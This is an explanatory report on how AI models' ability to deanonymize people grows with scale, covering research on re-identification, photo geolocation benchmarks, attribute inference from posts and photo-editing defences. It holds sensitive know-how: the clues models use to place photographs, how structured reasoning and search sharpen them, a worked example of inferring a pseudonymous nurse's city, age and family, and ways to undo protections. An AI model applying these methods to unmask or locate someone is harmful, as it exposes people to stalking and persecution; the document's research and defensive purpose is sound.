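# How the Ability of AI Models to Identify and Locate People Grows with Scale

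## What deanonymization is and how it is measured

Deanonymization is working out the real identity, or the other accounts, of someone who has not given their name. The target may be a patient in a hospital dataset, the writer of an unsigned letter, a stranger in a photograph, or the owner of a pseudonymous account, which has a lasting username not openly tied to a real name. Investigators have long done this by hand, and computer scientists have done it since the 1990s by matching one dataset against another. General-purpose AI models can now do parts of the work too. Many are multimodal, meaning they take in images as well as text, so one model can compare a person's posts and photographs with what is on the web.

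### Why a few facts are enough

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census tables to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) shared their five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth with nobody else. The estimate fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. In Sweeney's example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations. The city's voter list held only 54,805 people, so most of them would have a combination that nobody else on the list shared. Sweeney calls a combination of facts that can single people out in this way a quasi-identifier.

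The same calculation works for the whole country. Each bit of information halves the number of people who could match, so fewer than 29 bits are enough to single out one American. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code, sex and birth date together provide 29.7 bits. That figure assumes the three facts are independent, which they aren't quite. People of similar ages also cluster in college towns and retirement communities, so some people still share all three facts with someone else.

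The widely quoted 87% may well be too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap for certain, but suspected it came from the 1990 files, which gave ages by ZIP code only in five-year bands. Golle's method is the better documented of the two. In his results, replacing the full date of birth with the year alone cuts the share of unique people from 63% to 0.2%.

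A record of someone's tastes can have thousands of columns, almost all of them empty, which makes it far more distinctive than a census record with only a few. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their algorithm scored every record against the known facts, gave more weight to rarely rated films, and declared a match only when the best record scored well above the second best. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days.

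Those percentages come from a simulation that drew the outsider's knowledge from the records themselves. In a test on outside data, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only a few dozen public profiles from the film site IMDb with the Netflix records and found two people, both by a very wide margin. They called this a proof of concept and warned that it could not be used to estimate the share of IMDb users who could be found.

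People's movements can identify them, just as their tastes can. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser protected people little, since by their formula a tenfold loss of resolution reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth.

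Critics replied that people look unique in small datasets but would not in a national one. One put the unique share at about 1% of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on a million phone users and then modelled larger populations. They estimated that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people, with a mathematical lower bound of 22%. The 93% depends on their model, but even 22% would leave the dataset far from anonymous.

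To name a person who is unique in a dataset, someone needs a second list that includes the same facts alongside names. Sweeney bought one, the Cambridge voter list, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital datasets of the time often included all of these except the name.

### Practical obscurity

Nobody has taken that second step against most people who post under a pseudonym, because it was too much work. American lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. According to Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, the idea entered freedom-of-information law with a 1989 Supreme Court decision. A CBS correspondent had asked for the criminal record of a Pennsylvania man. The correspondent could have gathered the arrest information from local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's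 *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, but the Court let the government withhold the compiled record, so the labour of collecting these public facts still protected the man.

In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), Hartzog and Stutzman applied the idea to the internet and argued that users rely on obscurity for their privacy perhaps more than on anything else. An essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) acknowledged that a competent and determined searcher will always get through, and that the effort of searching deters only people who care less.

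So this protection depends on how much it costs to identify someone, and it can fail even if machines do nothing that a person could not. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models, the text-generating systems behind AI chatbots, pick up the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognise, at a much lower cost. The paper's AI agent, a model that searches the web and chooses its own next steps, cost between $1 and $4 per profile to run. The paper concludes that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous accounts.

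### The separate abilities

Lermen and colleagues describe deanonymization as first building a profile of the unknown person, then matching that profile to a known one. These steps depend on several abilities, and there is no reason to expect them all to improve at the same pace.

Image geolocation means inferring where a photograph was taken by using what it shows, without location metadata. Attribute inference means inferring personal facts, such as age, job, income or home town, from text or images that do not state them. Both reduce the number of people who could be behind an anonymous account. If a photograph places the account's owner in a town of 40,000 people, and the posts suggest she is a nurse in her fifties, perhaps a hundred candidates remain before anyone has checked a list of names.

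Recognising a face or a writer's style can lead to a name if there are other pictures of the person, or other texts that they signed, to compare with. Authorship attribution means naming the person who wrote a text from the text itself. Linking accounts means deciding that two accounts belong to one person, or that an account belongs to a particular named person, and it can draw on any kind of clue. Researchers who study writing style try to remove the effect of topic, since two people may both write about sailing, but someone linking accounts uses a shared interest in sailing as evidence, along with details such as the person's town, employer or bad knee.

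### Measures of success

For photographs, the natural measure is the distance between the guessed location and the true one. Suppose a model locates five photographs with errors of 0.4, 3, 18, 240 and 6,000 km. The median error is the middle value, 18 km. Researchers prefer the median to the mean because one bad guess can distort the mean, which here is over 1,250 km. They also report the share of guesses that fall within a fixed distance. In this example, one guess in five is within 1 km, about the size of a neighbourhood, and three in five are within 25 km, about the size of a city. A model can do well at 25 km and badly at 1 km, and the difference matters a great deal for a person's safety.

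A guess about identity is either right or wrong, and a system may also decline to guess. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identifies. For example, a system might try to identify the owners of 200 pseudonymous accounts, all of whom could in principle be found. If it names an owner for 80 of the accounts and gets 60 right, its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

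Neither number means much alone, because a system can trade one for the other by speaking up only when its confidence is high. The same invented system might do this:

| Guesses it keeps | Correct | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 60 | 75% | 30% |
| 40 | 36 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 5% |

Recall at 90% precision is the recall a system reaches when it withholds enough answers that 90% of those it gives are correct. In the table, it is 18%. Fixing the precision allows a fair comparison between a system that answers rarely and one that answers often.

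Accuracy also depends on the size of the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts among which the system looks for a match. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates, but only once in 10,000 tries on average with 10,000. Accuracy in a small pool can be a poor guide to accuracy in a large one. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the example of a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, which should be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. The rate of decline varies by method. In the studies the paper reviewed, some techniques based on location traces or images remained accurate in large populations, while some based on writing style did not.

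Most tests also guarantee that the right answer is somewhere in the pool, but real-world use comes with no such guarantee. Suppose a system correctly identifies half of the targets who are in the pool, names the wrong person for 2% of them, and wrongly names someone for 2% of the targets who are not in the pool. If all 10,000 targets are in the pool, it makes 5,000 correct identifications and 200 wrong ones, for a precision of 96%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are in the pool, the same system makes 50 correct identifications and 200 wrong ones, 198 of them for targets who are not in the pool, and its precision falls to 20%.

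In the hardest version, the system gets no list of candidates. It must identify a person who could be anyone in the world, often after searching the web for candidates, and some of the people it looks for may have left no trace there. A score from this open setting and a score from a pool of 1,000 people measure different things, even when both are called recall.

### What can grow

"Scale" usually refers to a model's parameters, training data, and training compute. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training data is the text and images the model learns from. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Together they shape the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can produce without looking anything up, such as what road signs in Uruguay look like or how a well-known blogger tends to phrase things.

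Reasoning effort and access to tools can also increase after training. Reasoning effort is how much computation a model uses to think before it answers, and many models let the user set it. Tools are what the model can use while it works, such as web search or a way to zoom in on an image. A model with search can find a person who isn't in its training data. A result for a model with search and high reasoning effort therefore isn't comparable to a result for another model with neither, because the comparison would attribute the tools' contribution to the model.

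Companies often keep the parameters and compute of their leading models secret, so a measure that doesn't rely on them is useful. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is only useful for a short time, because models tend to reach its maximum score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI therefore created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, 41 according to its *Overview* of the index, into one scale of general ability. When several models have taken the same tests, their results show which tests are harder, and models that do well on the harder tests get a higher ECI.

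The formula comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same steady gain in general ability can therefore look gradual on one test and abrupt on another, which bears on the dispute over whether abilities "emerge" suddenly.

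The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. The index uses benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release date. It measures breadth, so a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent at its own job. A rising ECI is therefore a reason to test directly whether a model has become better at identifying people.

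### Scores and harm

Researchers can only check guesses about people whose identities they already know, so even a good test may not show how well a method works on other people. Lermen and colleagues got some of these known identities from Hacker News users who had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links before testing. These users were not hiding their identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who are. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real targets, which seems plausible. But precision may not carry over, because it also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all.

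Deanonymization leads to harm only if someone wants to find the person, gets the model to help despite any training to refuse, and then acts on the name. The damage depends heavily on who is looking for whom. A government that unmasks a dissident can do more harm than a bored reader who unmasks a film reviewer, even if both use the same system with the same recall.

Even a method with low recall can put many people at risk, because it is easy to repeat across many accounts. With 1% recall and 90% precision, a method applied to a million identifiable accounts would correctly name 10,000 people and link about 1,100 accounts to the wrong person.

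## Working out where a photograph was taken

A phone usually stores its coordinates in each photograph it takes, and many websites delete them when the owner posts the picture. But the picture itself often contains enough evidence to place the photographer in a city or even on a street.

### The evidence in a picture

In a street photograph from Copenhagen, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out a mural with Danish words on it, a shop called Nordic Abaya and a bus-stop display that read "Nørrebrogade". The Danish words suggest the country, and Nørrebrogade is the name of a specific street. The example comes from *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, a paper by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues for a February 2026 conference.

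Most photographs contain no street name, so a model has to combine weaker clues. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined how Gemini 3 Flash explained its successful guesses on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, a set that excluded famous landmarks. When the guess was within 1 km, the model cited signs, which can narrow the location to a block, in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66% and building style in 56%. For its coarser successes, within 200 km, it cited the general type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%), which can narrow the location to a broad area such as a climate zone.

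Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on city panoramas. The model mentioned building style in 97% of its explanations, but its errors were smallest when it mentioned stations, bus stops or airports, followed by written text. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, sorted the clues GPT-4o used and found that it seldom mentioned light or shadow, although shadows can show which hemisphere a photograph comes from.

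To use these clues, a model needs the parametric knowledge to link a word to Danish, a style of kerb to Texas or a limestone-tinted lagoon to the coast of Yucatán. This may explain why, in Zhang and Cheng's test, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were close but a few were far off, giving a median error of about 1.1 km and a mean error of 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that the model either finds a decisive clue or falls back on a vague one. If all it has is a Spanish colonial building, it may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, which are thousands of kilometres apart. Di Gisi and colleagues saw this with a photograph of Marzamemi, a fishing village in Sicily. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it in Tyre, Lebanon, and, when they worded the instructions differently, in Crete.

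A model's explanations are weaker evidence than its guesses because, as Jay and colleagues warn, its written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. Zhang and Cheng describe Gemini checking its guesses against Google Maps and Street View, but they don't mention any such tools when describing their set-up, so the model may only have written that it checked.

### Systems built for the task

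Researchers worked on geolocation long before general-purpose models could do it. One approach, retrieval, finds the most similar picture in a large collection with known locations and returns that picture's location. Another, classification, divides the Earth into cells and trains a model to choose the right one. Large cells limit precision, but small cells leave too few training photographs in each. PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues published in 2024, chooses a region first and then refines the coordinates. They withheld the trained model because of the risk of misuse.

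The best evidence on what makes such systems work comes from *OpenStreetView-5M*, by Astruc, Dufour and colleagues. They collected 5.1 million roadside photographs from 225 countries and territories, with no training photograph within 1 km of a test photograph. They then took several ready-made image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a small add-on to turn those numbers into coordinates. Because the encoders stayed fixed, the scores show how much geography each had already learned.

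| Encoder size | What it had learned from | Correct country | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million parameters | LAION-2B (public web images) | 44.8% | 2,358 km |
| 1.8 billion | LAION-2B | 53.4% | 1,766 km |
| 300 million | DataComp (public web images) | 50.6% | 1,964 km |
| 300 million | OpenAI's private collection | 53.3% | 1,688 km |
| 300 million | OpenAI's collection, then street-level photographs | 56.5% | 1,481 km |

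With the same training data, an encoder six times as large gained almost nine percentage points, while better data gained nearly twelve with no increase in size. A small model trained on the right photographs can therefore outperform a much larger one, which matters for the reversals described below.

Astruc and colleagues combined their best design choices and retrained the whole system, which then identified the right country for 68% of the photographs and the right city for only 6%. It placed over half of them within 250 km. Plain retrieval from the training photographs, using the encoder already trained on street-level images, did better, with 73% for countries and 20% for cities.

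General-purpose models have overtaken PIGEON on at least one standard test, Im2GPS3k, which consists of about 3,000 photographs from Flickr. According to *SpotAgent* (2026), PIGEON places 11.3% of them within 1 km of where they were taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 1 km. The comparison may overstate GPT-4.1's ability, because these photographs had been public for years and some may have been in its training data.

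Specialised systems still seem to do better on roadside photographs. Grainge and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 500 images from OpenStreetView-5M, and it came within 100 km of the correct location on only 11.6% of them. That limit is stricter than the 250 km used above, but the gap in accuracy is very wide.

### Whether larger models do better

In a February 2025 study, Jay and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,602 images from Google Street View. Each image showed a single view in a random direction, taken within 10 km of one of 1,563 cities. The models wrote out their reasoning but had no tools. Street View has billions of images, so the models were very unlikely to have been trained on any of these exact views.

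OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km and the right country in 85% of cases. GPT-4o had a median error of 216 km, and the smaller GPT-4o mini had one of 381 km. The median errors of Google's Gemini 1.5 models were much closer together, at 287 km for Pro, 299 km for Flash and 305 km for the small Flash-8B.

Grainge and colleagues published their comparison in August 2025, and it gives the clearest case for size. One of their four sets resembles photographs from social media, and about 85% of its images contain some text. On that set, without search, the larger model beat the smaller one at every step in three families:

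| Family, from smallest to largest | Guesses within 1 km |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 30%, 52%, 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Flash, Pro | 22%, 36%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 32B, 72B | 9%, 31%, 36% |

GPT-4.1 shows the same rise on the two Flickr sets. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the rise stops at 32B (32 billion parameters), and the 72B version scores slightly lower.

In the same study, OpenAI's o3 was the best of all 25 models at naming the city across the four sets of images, but it came within 1 km on only 37% of the social-media-style images, far behind GPT-4.1. The likely reason for the low score is that o3 gave no usable answer about a third of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer 61% of the time.

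*Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, April 2026) found that in one model family, the largest model often did worst. The study tested nine small open models on naming the country where a photograph was taken, with no tools or extra training. It used three test sets: images from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Street View images; images from YouTube videos of cities; and a sample of 50,000 photographs from OpenStreetView-5M.

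| Model | GeoGuessr | City videos | OpenStreetView-5M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 36.3% | 45.0% | 30.3% |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 56.0% | 55.1% | 32.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 65.0% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 73.9% | 64.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 74.8% | 65.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.3% | 65.3% | 41.8% |

InternVL2.5 improves with size on all three sets. Its three versions use the same image encoder, so the gain must come from the language model, which presumably holds the knowledge of places. In Qwen3-VL, the 8B version does worse than the 2B on two of the three sets. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that the Qwen3-VL models also share an encoder, and they conclude that the problem is how the larger language model produces its answer.

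Bharadwaj and colleagues' data suggest that much of the trouble is in the scoring. A country name counted only if it exactly matched the dataset's spelling. If a model wrote "USA" where the dataset had "United States", the scoring program would discard the answer and move on to the model's next guess. The researchers also ran a version in which the models chose from a list of valid names. In that version, the 8B model beat the 2B on all three datasets, by about 9, 9 and 13 points.

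The version with the list isn't a clean test of geography either, because some small models do badly when given a long list of countries. InternVL2.5 1B, for example, fell from 36% to 3% on the GeoGuessr images. The fairest comparison is probably between the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, which both handled the list reasonably well. The 8B was 4 points behind the 4B on GeoGuessr and level with it on the other two sets. Doubling the size seems to have gained nothing, which is surprising, but less so than a real decline would be.

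Jay and colleagues report similarly odd results for Meta's Llama 3.2. The 90B version named the right country for only 37% of images, against 51% for the 11B version, yet its coordinates were closer, with a median error of 712 km against 891 km. The 90B version's lower country score is probably due to a problem with the form of its answers, so distance is the safer measure for comparing model sizes.

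Training data could explain any remaining reversal. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* includes a small experiment in its supplement that gave the smallest InternVL2.5 model (1B parameters) extra training on about 12,000 GeoGuessr images from 20 countries. Its accuracy on other images from the same countries rose from 40% to 79%, with gains of 46 points for rural scenes and 26 for urban ones. Part of the improvement may come from learning which countries are common in the dataset and how to spell them. Even so, the model had far more room to improve than its size suggested, consistent with what Astruc and colleagues found for encoders.

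These tests suggest that accuracy generally rises with model size, most clearly within one generation of one company's models. They don't justify predicting accuracy from parameter count alone, because a small model from one company can beat a much larger one from another. In Jay and colleagues' test, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 7B had a median error of 475 km, much lower than the 90B Llama's.

### Looking around, thinking longer and searching

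For 319 of their images, Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera, as a GeoGuessr player can, and guess again after each view. By the fifth guess, the mean error had fallen by 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28% for GPT-4o, but by only 14% for GPT-4o mini, so the larger models benefited more from the extra views. A single photograph doesn't offer extra views, but a video or several posts from the same place would serve a similar purpose.

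Zooming in should help models read small text, since many of them shrink an image before processing it. The weakest models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, the LLaVA family, process images at 336 by 336 pixels, which leaves a distant shop sign too blurred to read. These models are also older and weaker in general, so we can't tell from their scores how much the resolution matters.

Search sometimes helps models locate photographs and sometimes hurts. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top results of a Google Lens reverse-image search, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, which they blame on irrelevant results. The paper also reports that country accuracy fell from 80% to 4%. That seems inconsistent with half of the guesses being within 368 km, so the 4% figure may reflect another problem with the form of the answers.

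*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested web search and reasoning effort separately. Its EarthWhere benchmark, from October 2025, has 810 images in two parts. In the first part, models choose the country shown in each of 500 panoramas from four options, usually neighbouring countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro without search did best, at 68%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The panoramas contain little that anyone could type into a search engine, and web search lowered scores by 1.7% on average and GPT-4o's score by 13%.

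The second part uses 310 images from online videos in which people work out a location step by step. These have more detail, and search often helped. On the images from YouTube that called for coordinates, the share of guesses within 1 km changed as follows:

| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 51% | 64% |
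| o3, high reasoning effort | 55% | 55% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 47% |

One possible flaw is that each of these videos reveals the answer, so a model with search might sometimes find a page about the video itself. Shi and colleagues' results from October 2026 avoid that problem and show a smaller benefit. With simple instructions, web search raised GPT-5-mini's share of guesses within 1 km from 7.6% to 11.1%, while its share within 25 km fell from 39% to 38%. Search seems to help a model find the right street when it already has the right area.

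More reasoning helps up to a point. With search on, raising the effort of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 from low to medium improved their answers in EarthWhere's second part by 14% on images from the Chinese video site Bilibili and by 6% on YouTube images. Going from medium to high added nothing on average, though individual results varied. On text answers for the YouTube images, o3 rose from 80% to 90% while GPT-5 fell from 83% to 76%. Those figures seem to rest on only about 26 images, so a few lucky guesses could produce either change.

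How a tester structures the model's reasoning can matter more than the effort setting. Shi and colleagues had the model list the clues first, then narrow the location from country to street. GPT-5-mini placed 17% of photographs within 1 km using this procedure, compared with 11% using simple instructions and the same access to search. A test with simple instructions may therefore understate what a model can do.

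### The newest scores

The highest accuracy on a sizeable test of street-level images comes from Zhang and Cheng (June 2025), who found that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of 300 panoramas within 1 km and 82% within 25 km. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 48.7% within 1 km, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was next with 32%.

Those panoramas came from the world's 1,000 most populous cities, and each showed the view in all four directions, which makes a place easier to identify. A model's accuracy depends at least as much on the photograph as on the model. On Jay and colleagues' single views, many from smaller cities, o1 had a median error of 183 km. On 38 of Zhang and Cheng's panoramas, it placed 68% within 1 km and 97% within 25 km. Thirty-eight images are too few for a precise score, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

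Di Gisi and colleagues ran a test closer to real use, with personal photographs that had never been put online, most of them from Europe. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro identified the exact location for 66% of the photographs, came within 50 km for 78% and named the right country for 93%. "Exact" can mean the right city as well as the right spot, so the 66% isn't comparable to a share within 1 km. The sample is also small. The paper describes 100 photographs, but nearly all its percentages correspond to a whole number out of 41, so the scores may be based on fewer.

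In the same test, newer and larger Gemini models scored higher. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 39%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%. The best of the open models scored 27% with the same instructions.

Shi and colleagues used harder photographs, from which they had removed landmarks and anything else that directly gave the place away. Using web search and the structured procedure, Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% within 1 km and 58% within 25 km, with a median error of 9 km. Each photograph cost about 17 cents. An error of 9 km is small enough to name the right town for a typical holiday snapshot taken on an ordinary street.

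*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) reports a much lower result for the same model. Gemini 3 Flash came within 2,000 km on only 29% of the Flickr photographs in Im2GPS3k, whereas Shi and colleagues got it within 2,500 km on 95% of theirs. Differences between the photographs can't plausibly explain that gap, so the lower figure probably includes many missing or unreadable answers. In the April paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came within 25 km on 38% of the Flickr photographs, about level with PIGEON's 37%, and within 750 km on 62%, well below PIGEON's 72%.

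All of these models are older than the strongest ones on sale at the end of 2026. Given the trend within the Gemini family, their scores are probably a minimum for what is possible now.

### Where the guesses go wrong

Photographs of cities are easier to locate than photographs of the countryside. On the GeoGuessr images, Qwen3-VL 4B named the right country for 84% of urban scenes and 68% of rural ones, and on the city videos the figures were 69% and 42%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that all nine models did better on urban scenes. The gap almost vanished on the OpenStreetView-5M sample, where the programs that labelled scenes as urban or rural often disagreed.

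Models have trouble telling apart countries that look alike. In that sample, the best score for tropical scenes was 21%, against 77% for northern conifer forest. Dozens of countries have similar tropical vegetation, but only a few have northern forests, and those few have distinctive roads and buildings. The ranking can change with the dataset. On the GeoGuessr images, northern forest was harder to locate than Mediterranean landscapes.

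EarthWhere shows a large regional gap in accuracy. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km on 58% of the YouTube images, which are mostly from Europe and America, and on 2% of the Bilibili images, which are mostly from China. It came within 200 km on 86% and 53%, respectively. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. That is plausible, but the makers of the Bilibili videos may have chosen harder puzzles. Distinguishing the two explanations would require photographs of matched difficulty from both regions.

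This research has largely left out indoor photographs. Street View images are almost all outdoors, and Shi and colleagues used only outdoor scenes. Astruc and colleagues class people, animals and objects in a room as weak evidence of location, and judged by eye that 35% of the images in Im2GPS3k have no usable evidence. Low scores on that set are therefore partly due to the photographs, and no model could reach 100%. But a stalker may have a photograph taken inside a home, and these tests give little idea of how often a model could locate it.

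Testing on Street View images can also overstate a model's ability. GeoGuessr players recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's car, which is visible in the images. A model could learn the same trick, which would be useless for a photograph from someone's phone. Astruc and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping every continuous run of images from one contributor entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Zhang and Cheng cropped out Google's watermark. The GeoGuessr images that Bharadwaj and colleagues used still show the game's compass and map. Jay and colleagues argue that a particular view is almost certainly not in a model's training data. This is true of the exact image, but the training data may include the same street photographed from ten metres further on.

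Other features of Street View make the task harder than it would be with personal photographs. Google blurs licence plates, and the program sets the direction its cameras point, whereas people tend to photograph things they find interesting, which often identify a place. In Grainge and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 located 61% of social-media-style pictures to within 1 km, but only 12% of roadside ones to within 100 km. This suggests that the features that make Street View harder outweigh those that make it easier, and so that Street View tests understate the risk to a person's privacy.

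### Editing the photograph before posting it

Three papers from late 2026 propose ways to alter a photograph so that models misjudge where it was taken. The methods in all three greatly reduce accuracy at street level.

Removing the clues from a photograph, the obvious way to hide where it was taken, works poorly. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, Shi and colleagues found that painting over the telling details lowered the share of photographs placed within 1 km of their true location from 17% to 11%, and the model still placed 44% within 25 km. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, explain why with a photograph of a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio. After they erased the most distinctive shopfront, the model still identified the city from the remaining clues, but when they instead added a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí, it moved its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

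Shi and colleagues' defence, GeoShift, uses false clues of this kind. A model chooses another place with a similar climate, landscape and density of buildings. It then plans a few small changes, such as a different sign, that fit the false location, and an image editor makes them. In tests reported in October 2026, the best version had these effects:

| Attacking model, with web search | Within 1 km, before and after | Within 25 km, before and after |
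| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7%, 3.8% | 58.5%, 12.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0%, 2.5% | 48.4%, 9.1% |

The edits raised Gemini 3 Flash's median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Protecting a photograph took about 36 seconds and cost about 6 cents. Shi and colleagues also used a smaller open model to plan the edits, so that the planning could run on the user's own computer. This gave weaker protection, and Gemini 3 Flash still placed 9% of the photographs within 1 km of their true locations.

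Xu and colleagues' GeoCloak, from November 2026, tries removing, replacing and adding a clue in a photograph, and keeps the version that moves o3's guess the furthest. The edits also misled models that weren't used to choose them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 32% to 9% for the city and from 13% to 3% for the street. It still named the right country for 83% of the edited photographs, down from 99%. An older method that adds noise to the whole image lowered GPT-5's city accuracy just as far, so GeoCloak's main advantage is that the picture looks better afterwards.

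*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that uses an image-generating model to disturb a photograph's geographic signals, making slight changes across the whole picture but leaving the objects in the scene alone. After these changes, none of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, could place more than 5% of everyday photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. Claude Opus 4.5's share fell from 19% to 2%. The protection was much weaker at 25 km, where the five models still placed between 18% and 46% of the photographs within that distance.

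An attacker can also undo some of this protection. Claude Opus 4.5 placed none of a small, especially vulnerable subset of protected images within 1 km, but it placed 13% after Wang and colleagues ran them through a program that removes such changes. It placed 20% of unprotected copies that had gone through the same program. GeoShift's false signs should be harder to remove because they are ordinary parts of the picture, but they make the photograph untrue, which rules the method out for news or evidence. All three methods work only if the owner applies them before posting the photograph, so they can't protect pictures that are already online.

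## Inferring personal attributes from text and images

Besides where they have been, people give away their age, job and family status in passing, even when they never state them.

### From clue to fact

In an invented example, a pseudonymous account in Britain posts four remarks over a few months. The writer says the Supertram broke down on the way home from a night shift. Their ward is two people short, and they are still on Band 5. Their school year was the first that could get an A-star. Their youngest child is learning to drive in "my ex's car".

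Supertram, Sheffield's tram network, also runs to Rotherham, but a model would choose Sheffield because far more people live there. Band 5 is a pay grade in the National Health Service, and someone on that grade who works on a ward is probably a nurse. The A-star is ambiguous because the grade was introduced in 1994 for exams taken at 16 and in 2010 for those taken at 18, which would make the writer about 48 or about 34. The writer is probably about 48, because the youngest child is taking driving lessons. Learners must be at least 17, and few people of 34 have a youngest child that old. The mention of an ex suggests that the writer is a separated parent.

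None of the remarks reveals the writer's sex. A model that has to guess without further clues relies on how common each answer is, so it will probably answer "woman", because most British nurses are women.

### Why this is inference rather than recall

A model might get the same answers if it had memorised the person's posts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Beyond Memorization*, using 720 of the longer Reddit comments from their test. They gave models the start of each comment and compared what the models wrote next with the real ending. The only close matches were passages that appear on many web pages, such as web addresses, two well-known jokes and a paragraph of legal text.

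That check would miss a model that had learned a fact about someone but could not repeat the text. Testing on invented people avoids this problem because there are no facts about them to memorize. On 525 synthetic examples that Staab and colleagues built, GPT-4 still inferred 74% of the hidden attributes.

The model can infer personal attributes from general knowledge, without already knowing anything about the person. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne because drivers there make that manoeuvre.

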